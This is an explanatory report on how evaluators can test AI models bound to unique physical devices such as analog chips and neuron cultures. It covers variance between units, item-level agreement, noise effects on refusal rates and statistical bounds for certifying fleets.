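# Independent evaluation of AI models that exist as unique physical devices

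## What a hardware-bound model is and what evaluators lose without a file

Independent evaluation of an AI model is testing by people other than its developer. They measure what the model can do, how often it fails and whether its safeguards hold. Governments, customers and the developer use the findings to decide whether to release, buy or restrict it. Evaluators developed their usual methods for models that are computer files. A hardware-bound model is a trained model that no file captures completely, because its behaviour depends on the physical state of one device, and nobody can reproduce it exactly on another. Examples are an analog chip that has learned its task in place and a culture of living neurons on electrodes.

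No leading AI model is bound to its hardware today. Current knowledge about evaluating such models comes from small analog and biological devices, simulations, quantum computers (which also differ from one machine to the next), and the certification of products unrelated to AI. Evaluators most need to know whether results from one device hold for other devices of the same design, and whether the evaluation can be done remotely.

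### Why a file is enough for an ordinary model

An ordinary neural network is a list of numbers called weights, plus a short program that sets the order in which to use them. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the largest models have around a trillion weights. To run the network, a computer multiplies the input by some of the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats these steps for each layer.

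Nothing in the list refers to a particular machine. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, a paper on the philosophy of mind, Kleiner (2024) traces this to the instruction set architecture, the specification of every operation that a type of processor can carry out. Manufacturers may implement the specification with faster or smaller circuits, but a program that relies only on the specified operations will run on any processor that implements it. Copying the weights to a second suitable machine therefore produces a second copy of the model.

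### How an analog chip holds a weight

In an analog chip a weight is a physical property of a component. The usual layout, as Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ROMER*, is a crossbar: a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Every cell has a conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through it, and engineers set that conductance to represent one weight. They apply the input numbers as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage across it, so each cell performs one multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law the currents that flow into a column wire add up. The current at the foot of a column is therefore

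I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

where G stands for the conductances in that column and V for the input voltages. This is the weighted sum that the network needs. With two cells of 2 and 3 microsiemens and inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the column carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamperes. The attraction is energy. In a digital computer, fetching a number from a separate memory chip can cost orders of magnitude more than multiplying it, as Pandey, Wu and colleagues point out in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026), and in a crossbar the weights never travel.

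Storing weights as conductances is imprecise. A cell meant to hold 3 microsiemens may hold 2.9 or 3.1, and the value may drift afterwards. Zhou and colleagues treat the error as a random factor on each weight, so that the chip holds w(1 + ε) where the engineers intended w. They fitted the size of ε to measurements on a real chip, added the rounding error of the converters that turn currents back into numbers, and ran language models in simulation with that noise. On a standard test text, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a model with 16 billion weights, had a perplexity of 18.94 without noise. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With the noise of a chip at 25°C it rose to 23.83, and at 80°C to 28.36. The file was the same in all three cases, so the results of evaluating that model on such a chip would depend on the chip's temperature.

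In their review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) conclude that engineers cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights from one analog device to another. They have to train or at least fine-tune it on the system that will run it, and may have to do so again as the weights drift.

### Mortal computation

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, described a learning procedure that exploits unknown properties of the hardware, such as connections or nonlinear responses that vary from one device to the next. The learned values are, in the passage that Kleiner quotes, "only useful for that specific hardware instance". Hinton named this kind of computation "mortal" because it dies with the hardware. Conventional software is "immortal" in this sense because its weights outlast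 any machine that runs them.

Kleiner notes that Hinton's text allows two readings. Mortal computation may be ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer happens to know, in which case an evaluator who measured the device thoroughly enough could write the missing file. Or it may go beyond what conventional programs can compute, in which case measurement might never produce a faithful copy. Theory favours the first reading for analog electronics. Ulmann and colleagues describe mathematical results showing that an analog computer that tolerates small disturbances can compute nothing that a digital one cannot. The remaining obstacle is the practical difficulty of measuring every relevant component finely enough before it changes. Experiments would have to establish how close an approximate copy can come.

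### Three grades of binding

What an evaluator loses depends on how the model got into the device.

A model is least bound to its hardware when engineers train it in software and then write the weights into analog cells. The original digital weights are the reference file. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) lists among the field's milestones a 2023 IBM chip with 34 tiles that can each store 512 × 512 weights, about 8.9 million in all. An evaluator can run the reference file of such a chip on any computer, but how far the chip departs from the file is an open question. If corrective training changes the weights on the chip, the file describes an earlier version of the model. According to *Lock-in EP* (2026), networks loaded onto analog hardware often need one or more rounds of such training before they perform well, and drift and component failures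 commonly follow.

A second grade of binding arises when training happens in the device and no file ever exists. *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues, 2023) describes such a circuit, built at the University of Pennsylvania from 32 self-adjusting elements. Each element is a pair of transistors that share a capacitor, whose voltage, the gate voltage, sets how well both transistors conduct. One transistor belongs to a "free" network and the other to a matching "clamped" network. The experimenters apply an input to both networks and the correct output to only the clamped one. A small circuit at each pair then charges or discharges the capacitor at a rate proportional to V_F² − V_C², where V_F and V_C are the voltage drops across the free and clamped transistors. The adjustment stops when the two networks agree, which means that the free network now produces the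 correct output on its own. The circuit learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, in about five seconds of training, and no computer calculated the updates.

A file of the 32 measured gate voltages would not reproduce the model on a second board, because the same voltage can produce a different conductance there. The conductance of a transistor in this circuit is proportional to its gate voltage minus both a threshold of about 0.7 volts and the average voltage at its two ends. If the gate is at 1.0 volts and the average is 0.2, the difference is 0.1 volts. If the matching transistor on another board has a threshold 0.03 volts higher, the difference falls to 0.07 volts and the conductance is 30% lower. Training also makes the learned state depend on the board. Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*,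 found that slight faults in the elements push their gate voltages steadily in one direction while learning is on. Where the task leaves a combination of voltages undetermined, this push alone determines its final value, so part of the learned state comes from that circuit's faults.

Engineers have good reason to accept this. Pandey and colleagues simulated larger networks of the same type and trained three with mismatched transistors and noisy measurements. All three reached 96.9% on a handwritten-digit test, against 98.06% for a flawless version. Training in place compensates for a unit's defects, which ties the trained model to that unit.

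In the tightest grade, the device keeps changing while people use it. The CL1, made by the Australian company Cortical Labs, houses about 800,000 human neurons on an array of 64 electrodes. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical description in which a culture's state at each step depends on its previous state and on what has just happened to it. "Nothing" counts as a possible event, because cultures also change when left alone. The rule that such a model cannot be copied has a partial exception. *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026) describes moving a learned map, which turns neural activity into answers, from one culture to another with equivalent dynamics. Only the map was transferred, not the tissue, and this cut the second culture's training to minutes.

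All these devices are far smaller than leading AI models. Wright and colleagues count fewer than 100 million weights on any analog crossbar chip so far. The chip company TetraMem finished designing its MLX300 for manufacture in October 2026. According to *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026), it can store up to 64 million weights, so a trillion-weight model would fill more than 15,000 of them. Nonlinear circuits of the Pennsylvania type have had at most 32 transistor elements in hardware. Pandey and colleagues trained one with 13,664 elements to produce sentences from a vocabulary of 122 words, but only in simulation. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (Abbott and Machta, 2026) describes a circuit that imitates the architecture of today's language models, but it too has only been simulated. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for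 Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CL1 culture of living neurons distinguished a handwritten 0 from a 1 with 95.6% accuracy. With four symbols, accuracy fell to 50.6%, where guessing would give 25%.

A model can be built permanently into a chip without being hardware-bound. Wright and colleagues describe how the startup Taalas wired Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, into a chip's circuitry. The circuits are digital and Meta publishes the weights, so an evaluator can check the chip against a file. Wright and colleagues want to fix a trillion or more weights in the physical structure of an analog medium such as nanostructured glass. They support the idea with rough calculations but have not built such a device. They expect the manufactured network to differ from the trained one, and programmable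 circuits alongside it might have to correct the differences.

### What copying gives evaluators

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, university groups and commercial testing firms all evaluate AI models. Few of them ever hold the file containing a leading model's weights. Most send inputs through the developer's interface and read the outputs, though some now have staff in a developer's offices. Evaluators who never hold the file still lose out when none exists, because much of what the developer can do by copying it reaches them through the interface.

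The most obvious benefit of a file is that evaluators can run more trials. A developer can run the same weights on thousands of processors, and an evaluator can use many of them at once. This matters most for rare failures. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one trial in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent trials without seeing it. If each trial takes an hour, 1,000 copies finish in three hours, while a single device needs 125 days and may drift during that time.

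Each of those trials also starts with the same weights and nothing carried over from the previous conversation, unless the evaluator wants it to be. The usual statistics for independent samples therefore apply, and an evaluator who sees something odd can try the same input again. An evaluator can also put one question in two wordings to effectively the same model. With a neural culture, the first wording may change the culture before it receives the second.

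Developers can also supply altered copies. A copy without safeguards, or with extra training on a dangerous task, gives an idea of what someone determined to misuse the model could get out of it. Comparing the copy with the original is informative because the two differ only in the alteration, and the original stays intact whatever happens to the copy. With a unit trained in place, an evaluator would have to alter the only specimen.

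Copying also gives some assurance that the tested model is the deployed one. A developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that in practice changes if any weight changes, and record it at testing and again at release. An evaluator who can only use the model through an interface cannot see the file, and a developer could quietly swap versions, but good records can still show whether customers got the same file. When a company sells analog units, the unit tested and the unit a customer receives are different physical objects, even if the company is honest.

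Evaluators can test a model through an interface without having a copy of it. Schottlender and colleagues, who work in Dresden, tested a culture in Melbourne over the internet. They could not get a second specimen of the same culture that way, and they caution that their figures are evidence about one biological substrate, not estimates for cultures in general.

### Digital models vary too

Ordinary models do not behave identically on every machine either. Computers round their results, so the order of operations matters. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. Different processors add up long sums in different orders, and so may a single processor under different loads. The resulting discrepancies are usually tiny, but when two candidates for the next word are nearly tied, they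 can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from that point.

Two digital computers running the same model can give slightly different outputs, but their weights are identical. The variation comes from the arithmetic and does not build up over months of use. Engineers can remove it by fixing the order of operations, though this slows the computation somewhat. In analog units, the weights themselves differ. Each unit has its own errors, and without a reference file there is nothing to correct them against. These errors affect results even in simple tasks. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) compared five chips with the software network they were meant to reproduce. Across all chips and repetitions, nearly one in ten test samples received a different answer from the software's at least once, whereas two digital computers running that software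 would seldom disagree on any sample.

### What the evaluator has to decide

Without a file, an evaluator has to begin by measuring how much units of one design differ from each other, and how much a single unit's results vary when it repeats a test. Those measurements determine how many units to test and how confidently anyone can extend the results to the rest. The evaluator then needs access to the device, and can travel to it, work over a network, or have it moved to a laboratory, which may disturb it. The test plan has to account for the lack of a spare copy and the possibility that restoring the device to its earlier state may be impossible. Some tests could run on a digital substitute, provided that the evaluator can show how closely it matches the unit. Finally, somebody has to write the certificate and decide whether it covers a design, a batch or a single device.

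## Measuring how much one device differs from another

Two devices of the same design will rarely give an evaluator identical results. Part of the difference is lasting, as when a transistor on one chip has a higher threshold voltage than its counterpart on another. The rest is noise, which would also appear if the evaluator tested one chip twice. Repeating the test on one device averages out the noise but doesn't show how much that device differs from the others. The evaluator therefore has to measure the lasting differences and the noise separately.

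### Splitting the variation

The procedure is to give the same test items to several units and to repeat the whole test several times on each. Between-unit variation is how much results differ from one unit to another on the same test. Within-unit variation is how much they differ when one unit repeats it. A simple model treats the score of a single run as a sum:

score = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average score of the design, u is the lasting departure of this unit from that average, and e is the chance error of this run. If u and e are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

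variance of a single run = σ²_between + σ²_within

To estimate σ²_within, the evaluator computes the variance of the repeats on each unit and averages it over the units. Estimating σ²_between takes a correction, because a unit's average over r repeats still contains a little chance error:

σ²_between = variance of the unit averages − σ²_within / r

Suppose three chips average 90%, 92% and 94% over four repeats each, and repeats on any one chip have a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of the three averages is 4, of which chance error accounts for 0.25. Subtracting that leaves 3.75 for differences between the chips, a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If the result is negative, the evaluator has found no difference between chips beyond what noise would produce.

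Testing one unit many times measures only σ²_within, while testing many units once each measures the sum of the two variances without showing how much of it comes from lasting differences between units. All units also need to be tested on the same items. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, two random samples of 200 such requests will typically give rates about three percentage points apart, even on the same unit, and an evaluator who gave each unit its own sample would mistake this for a difference between units. The method also assumes that a unit is in the same state at the start of every repeat, which may not be true of a culture of living neurons.

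A digital device provides a baseline without analog noise. *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Event-Driven SNN Deployment on Low-Cost Neuromorphic FPGAs* (2026) describes an image classifier on a reprogrammable digital chip. Across five runs totaling 50,000 answers, the classifier never changed its answer to an image, so its accuracy was 87.40% every time. An evaluator could run a device like this through the same test equipment to check whether the equipment adds noise.

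### Five chips from Edinburgh

*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* reports such a measurement on real hardware. Engineers at the University of Edinburgh built a network of 16 neurons into a chip that sorts tiny black-and-white images of arrows into up, down, left and right. The software version of the network gets 98.65% of them right. The engineers made ten chips, picked five at random, and ran all 4,078 test images ten times on each. They recharged the power supply before every image so a falling voltage could not affect the results.

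Repeats on the same chip varied little, with a standard deviation below 0.14 percentage points, or about six images. The chips differed more from each other. On average, the best chip scored 0.84 points (34 images) below the software, and the worst scored 2.18 points (89 images) below it. The paper's abstract gives a deviation of 2.7%, which does not match these detailed results. The engineers had predicted 0.39 points of the shortfall from the chip's layout, mainly because they could build capacitors only in multiples of a standard size. Every chip shares that part of the shortfall, so it belongs to μ in the formula.

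These figures are enough to estimate roughly how much of the variance comes from differences between chips. Five averages that span 1.34 points must have a standard deviation between 0.47 and 0.73 points, wherever the middle three lie. Even at the lower end, the variance between chips is about 0.22, compared with at most 0.02 within a chip. Differences between chips therefore account for at least nine-tenths of the variance of a single run.

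An evaluator with only one of these chips could easily be misled. Ten repeats would measure that chip's average to within about 0.05 points, but another chip could still score more than a full point higher or lower. The estimate of the spread between chips is also rough, because it comes from only five chips. If chip averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from five units runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

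### Agreement item by item

Two units can get the same score but fail on different items. If each answers 950 of 1,000 items correctly, they may fail on the same 50 or on two entirely separate sets of 50. In the second case, a developer who fixed every failure found on one unit would have fixed none of the other's. In a safety test, it matters which harmful requests get through, so the evaluator should compare units item by item as well as by score.

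Noise complicates that comparison too, because a unit may disagree with itself. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that units A and B answer a particular item correctly. A run on A and a run on B disagree with probability p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A). Two runs on the same unit disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the average of this over the two units is p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

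excess disagreement = (p_A − p_B)²

If device A answers an item correctly 90% of the time and device B 20%, two runs on different devices disagree 74% of the time, while two runs on the same device disagree 25% of the time, averaged over A and B. The excess disagreement is 49 percentage points, which is the square of the difference between the two success rates (0.7² = 0.49). An evaluator can estimate it directly by counting how often pairs of runs disagree on each item, then averaging over all items. Two devices with equal overall scores can have a large excess because they may succeed on different items.

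The Edinburgh chips did not always match the software on 9.7% of images, or about 396, which is more than four times the shortfall of the worst chip. This figure needs careful interpretation because it can only grow as the number of runs increases, and it combines images on which one chip always differed from the software with images on which every chip occasionally did. Some of the mismatches may have been improvements, since the software itself misclassifies about 55 images.

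Arrows pointing down were slightly over-represented among the mismatched images, but the engineers found nothing else in the images that set them apart. The mismatches came from the circuit, where each neuron compares two voltages and outputs a 1 if the first is higher. For 89% of the neurons that produced a wrong bit, the software model had predicted a voltage difference below 30 millivolts. The measured differences typically departed from the predicted ones by about 18 millivolts, enough to reverse many close comparisons. An evaluator who has the reference file can therefore list the fragile items before testing the hardware and use most of the repeat tests on them. Evaluators can't make such a list for a unit trained in place, so they can find its fragile items only by repeating tests.

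The share of items that nearly all units get right is another useful measure. In *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023), Drolet, Dawant and colleagues computed it for a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They simulated writing the network's weights into a crossbar 10,000 times, with errors based on measurements of real titanium-oxide memory cells. The share of test points that at least 95% of the simulated crossbars classified correctly was only 18.5%. It rose to 79.5% when the researchers included the hardware's errors in the training.

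The contrast between the ordinary network and the specially trained one depends heavily on the cut-off. If 90% of the crossbars have to be right instead of 95%, the ordinary network reaches 71% of the points and the specially trained one reaches 87.5%. An evaluator who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could make the same design look fragile or fairly robust. Fixing the cut-off in advance or publishing the whole curve is safer.

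Two units that agree on every answer may still compute different things. In *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026) simulated chips that process information with light and found that classification accuracy can stay high even when the optical transformation has changed substantially. A classifier reports only the class with the highest score, so its internal scores can change a lot without changing the answer. Evaluators should record the raw scores where the equipment gives access to them.

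Before comparing raw outputs, the evaluator should subtract whatever all units have in common, because it can hide the differences between them. *LCAP* (2026) describes a network designed to supply a separate correction for each optical chip. Chips from one design can have different lasting errors that call for different corrections, but in an early prototype, chip-specific variation made up only 0.11% of the size of the corrections.

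### Refusal rates under simulated noise

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) tested two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which are closer than image classifiers to the models that safety evaluators usually test. They simulated programming noise, the error left after a weight is written to a memory cell, and based its size on measurements of a 64-core IBM chip. One of their tests was XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. A well-behaved model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the others.

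Without noise, Phi-3-mini refused 82.0% of the harmful prompts. Over ten runs with noise, it refused 73.3 ± 6.7%. Llama-3.2-1B went from 77.0% to 79.1 ± 8.7%. The ± values are standard deviations across the ten runs, so they describe how far single runs lie from their mean. The uncertainty of the mean is smaller by a factor of √10, or 2.1 points for Phi-3-mini and 2.7 for Llama. Phi-3-mini's fall of 8.7 points is therefore well beyond chance, while Llama's rise of 2.1 points could be due to chance.

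With noise, Llama's refusal rate had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across runs. If the rates follow a normal distribution, two runs picked at random would differ by almost ten points on average. Llama might refuse 84% of the harmful prompts in one run and 74% in the other. An evaluator who looked only at the means would miss this variation and conclude that noise had left Llama's refusals intact.

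Each draw of noise seems to have made the model more or less likely to refuse in general. If noise had changed the answer to each prompt independently, the standard deviation for Phi-3-mini could not have exceeded √(0.733 × 0.267 / 200), or 3.1 points. The observed value is more than twice that, and Llama's is three times its own limit of 2.9. A longer list of prompts would not reduce this kind of spread. Inconsistent grading by GPT-4 could have added to it, since the researchers ran the test once for each draw of noise and did not measure how much the results vary when the same test is repeated.

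Büchel and colleagues then retrained both models to tolerate noise. They had the original models generate 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, then trained a copy of each to imitate the original while adding random errors to the copy's weights. They also trimmed the largest weights after every training step. In a separate comparison, trimming raised average accuracy by 2.5 points, while the random errors raised it by 0.5. The largest weight sets the scale for converting all the others into conductances, so trimming the outliers gives small weights higher conductances and makes the noise smaller relative to them.

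Results for Phi-3-mini, in per cent, with standard deviations over ten noise runs:

| Test | Original, no noise | Original, with noise | Retrained, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 69.4 | 63.3 ± 1.6 | 65.1 ± 0.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.9 | 58.5 ± 8.1 | 71.4 ± 1.0 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 83.5 | 73.4 ± 6.6 | 80.6 ± 0.7 |
| Prompts with all instructions followed (IFEval) | 51.9 | 44.8 ± 3.4 | 49.8 ± 0.4 |
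| Harmful prompts refused (XSTest) | 82.0 | 73.3 ± 6.7 | 80.7 ± 2.5 |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 18.4 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | 16.5 ± 3.1 |

Retraining cut the spread in Phi-3-mini's refusals of harmful prompts from 6.7 points to 2.5, a larger drop than chance would readily produce in ten runs. Independent changes on single prompts could explain the remaining spread. For Llama, the spread fell from 8.7 points to 2.4. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts did not become steadier, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points before retraining and 4.3 after.

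The retrained Llama also behaves differently from the original even without noise. It refuses 88.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 77.0% for the original, and 16.4% of harmless ones, compared with 8.0%. An evaluator would have to treat it as a new model and could not carry over findings about the original.

The table also shows why an evaluator has to measure the spread separately for each test. Under the same noise, the original Phi-3-mini varied by 1.6 points on MMLU and by 8.1 on GSM8K. On MMLU the researchers only compared the probabilities that the model gave to four answer letters. On GSM8K the model had to write out its reasoning, and one mistake can make all the later steps wrong, which probably explains much of the difference. Measuring between-unit variation on MMLU alone would badly underestimate it for longer tasks.

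A small spread can also occur because all the units perform close to guessing. When Büchel and colleagues multiplied the noise by 1.5, the original Phi-3-mini's average over nine tests fell from 62.9% to 50.1%, and the spread rose from 2.6 points to 7.0. When they doubled the noise, the average fell to 33.6% and the spread shrank to 5.0.

### What a noise run stands for

Büchel and colleagues did not run either model on a physical chip, so treating their ten noise runs as ten chips is an interpretation. It has some support, because programming noise stays fixed while a model runs, and *RACE-AIMC* (2026) points out that a real chip likewise keeps its own pattern of errors from one calculation to the next. A simulation that drew new errors for every calculation would not represent any real chip, because the errors would average out over the test.

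However, a single draw of programming noise represents writing the weights once, which could mean writing them to a second chip or rewriting them on the same one. Büchel and colleagues distinguish programming noise from differences between memory cells, most of which engineers remove by writing each cell, reading it back and correcting it until it is close to its target. Real chips may also have cells that no longer respond or converters that are slightly off, and rewriting would not fix these faults. The spread in refusal rates is therefore only an indication of how much chips might differ. To measure how much they do differ, evaluators would have to program several chips from one reference file, rewrite each chip a few times, and run the test several times after each rewrite. They could then separate the variance between chips from the variance between rewrites of the same chip and between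 repeats of the test.

This difficulty is worse for units trained in place. They differ partly because of their hardware and partly because of their training, which may have gone differently on each unit. Separating the two causes would require training the same unit several times, and each new run would erase the model the evaluator came to test.

### Weights that suit only one device

How much units differ also depends on how the developer trained them. A developer can adjust the weights to one device's faults or look for weights that work tolerably on many devices. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches in simulation in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*. Their network ended in a mesh of interferometers, which split a beam of light, delay one part and recombine the two. Each simulated device had its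 own random errors in the splitting and the delays. One existing method, which guides training with a digital model fitted to the particular device, reached 92.3% accuracy on a handwritten-digit test. Accuracy fell to 58.6% when the researchers copied those weights to other devices with errors of the same size.

Sharpness-aware training changes what the training tries to minimise. The usual target is the loss L, a measure of the network's errors. The new target adds a penalty:

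L + α‖∂L/∂Θ‖

Θ stands for the device's adjustable settings, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large wherever a small change in the settings would quickly increase the loss. To keep the computation manageable, the algorithm takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates how the settings should change from there, and applies that change to the original settings. Training settles in a region where the loss is low all around, so the loss stays low on another device with slightly different errors. With this method, the network scored 96.1% on its own device and 95.2% on others.

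The result is two years old, but more recent work supports the idea behind it. Bashir and colleagues analysed small deviations mathematically and concluded that reducing one chip's error by compensating for its faults raises the expected error on other chips. In simulations, they also found shared settings that worked on chips not used in training, provided those chips came from the same manufacturing distribution.

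*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) shows how quickly copied weights lose accuracy as components become less uniform. The researchers copied one set of software weights into simulated circuits whose transistor thresholds varied at random. With a variation of 1.3 millivolts, the circuits kept 93.3% accuracy. At 3 millivolts, the median accuracy of ten circuits was 86.7%, and at 5 millivolts it was 76.7%, with the worst circuit at 53%. The researchers then retrained the four worst circuits individually and raised their accuracy from 53–63% to 88–96%.

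Retraining nearly restored the scores of these four circuits. But each now has weights fitted to its own faults, so the four may make different mistakes despite their similar scores. An evaluator should ask the developer whether deployed units share the same weights or have individually adjusted ones. Individual adjustment can narrow the gap in scores, but only an item-by-item comparison would show whether the units behave alike.

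### Temperature, age and supply voltage

Differences in test conditions can easily be mistaken for differences between units. Xu and colleagues also tested a physical chip that computes with tiny silicon rings, whose optical properties depend on temperature. As they warmed it from 21°C to 23°C, the accuracy of a network trained in the standard way dropped from 80% to 7% on a test where guessing gives about 10%. Two laboratories that tested this chip at those two temperatures could conclude that they had tested two units, one good and one broken. The same group had earlier seen accuracy fall from 99% to 67% with a change of 0.2°C.

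Sharpness-aware training also helped when the temperature control was removed. With the room at 20°C, the network trained this way scored 91%, and the standard one scored 52%. The developer's training method therefore affects how tightly an evaluator has to control temperature.

Age has a similar effect. Büchel and colleagues simulated the gradual loss of conductance in phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of material. The original Phi-3-mini scored 43.5% on a medical exam one minute after programming, 35.8% after a month and 29.3% after a year. On a test of school science, the standard deviation between runs also grew, from 0.6 points after one minute to 3.8 after a year, so the scores of units that start out alike may diverge as they age. An evaluator who compared a new unit with a year-old one would confuse the effects of drift with differences between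 units.

The remedy is to test all units at the same temperature, the same length of time after programming and on the same equipment. It also helps to test them in random order and to retest the first unit at the end to check that its results have not changed.

Uniform test conditions can hide differences that matter in use if the conditions are mild. With a full power supply, the Edinburgh engineers' five chips scored within 1.4 points of each other. In a separate experiment, the engineers stopped recharging the supply between operations, let the voltage fall, and counted how many operations each chip completed before its error rate passed 5%. Two chips lasted 70 to 100 operations, and the other three lasted up to 500.

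## What tests on some devices say about the rest

After testing a few units, an evaluator might claim that one of those units is safe, that most units of the design are safe, or that every unit is safe. "Safe" here means that a unit fails no more often than an agreed limit, such as one trial in 1,000. Running more trials on one unit strengthens the claim about that unit, but strengthening the claim about most units requires testing more units. A claim about every unit requires tests on nearly all of them, or good reason to think that the units share any faults they have.

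### Many trials on one unit

Suppose a unit fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the largest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is 1% after 300 such trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

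*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small medical trials. Its example concerns cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the true rate of hearing loss with the treatment is no higher than 28%. That is below 31%, but a rate of 28% would be only a small improvement, so they can't conclude that the treatment works well.

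The bound applies to the kind of input the evaluator used, so it does not cover rare worst cases that an attacker might search for. It also assumes that the unit doesn't change. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examines data-centre machines that return wrong results without reporting an error. Before a machine enters service, its operators run stress tests and a short training job, and compare the job's outputs with known correct values. Some of the faulty machines passed these checks at first and began to fail them only after a period of use. A unit trained in place can be compared only with its own earlier answers, because there are no independently computed values for it.

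Repeated trials on one unit give no information about how units differ from one another, however many trials the evaluator runs. Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating them as if they did. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each produces ten measurements from a sample of only two mice. In a random sample of 200 published animal experiments, Lazic and colleagues found that 46% had counted the wrong thing as their sample size, and only 22% had clearly counted the right one.

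Pseudoreplication is harder to spot when the evaluator has tested several units. Suppose ten units each complete 300 trials without a failure. Together, the 3,000 trials suggest a failure rate below 0.1%, which is a fair claim about the average of those ten units but not about the whole design. If 20% of all units failed every trial, a random sample of ten would still include none of them 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The clean record is therefore compatible with an average failure rate of 20% across the design.

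### The share of bad units

To make a claim about most units, the evaluator can use the same formula and count units instead of trials. If a share q of all units is bad and the evaluator draws k units at random, the chance that all k are good is (1 − q)ᵏ. If all k turn out to be good, the 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

This assumes that the test detects every bad unit. If it detects only a fraction d of them, all k units pass with probability (1 − dq)ᵏ, and the evaluator has to divide the bound by d.

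| Units tested, all passing | Share that may still be bad | The same, if the test catches half of the bad units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

By these numbers, testing a handful of units is not enough on its own to certify a design. Even if five units all pass, almost half of the units built to that design could still be bad. To conclude more from five passes, an evaluator needs knowledge from outside the tests, such as how the developer makes the units.

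The fraction d of bad units that the test catches depends on the number of trials per unit, and it affects how many units the evaluator needs to test. Suppose a bad unit fails in one trial out of 100. With 100 trials per unit, the test catches 63% of bad units, so if 59 units all pass, up to 7.8% of units could still be bad. With 300 trials per unit, the test catches 95% of bad units, and the upper limit falls to 5.2%. More trials per unit could lower that limit only to 5%, so the evaluator should use any further time to test more units.

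If one of the 59 units fails, the bound rises to 7.8%. To keep it at 5% with one failure allowed, the evaluator needs 93 units and must choose that number before testing starts. An evaluator who started with 59 and added another 34 only after seeing a failure would accept a design with 5% bad units 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Small fleets

The formula for q assumes an unlimited supply of units, but large analog systems or neural cultures may exist in such small numbers that the evaluator is asking about a fixed fleet. If one unit in a fleet of 20 is bad and the evaluator tests m of them, the chance of catching it is m/20. A 95% chance therefore requires testing 19 of the 20, so it makes sense to test them all.

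Sampling is more likely to find a fault when more units have it. If two of the 20 units are bad, testing 16 gives at least a 95% chance of catching at least one. If five are bad, testing nine is enough. Knowing the fleet's size helps less in larger fleets. For the same chance of catching at least one of ten bad units among 1,000, an evaluator has to test about 258, not many fewer than the 299 the table gives for an unlimited supply.

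Even testing the whole fleet doesn't quite establish that every unit is safe. Each result stated at 95% confidence carries its own 5% risk of error, so with 20 units the evaluator should be prepared for one result to be wrong. One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the units, which leaves 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each. Because 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, each unit needs twice as many trials without a failure as before. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, that means about 6,000 trials on every unit, or 250 days if a trial takes an hour.

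### Predicting the score of a new unit

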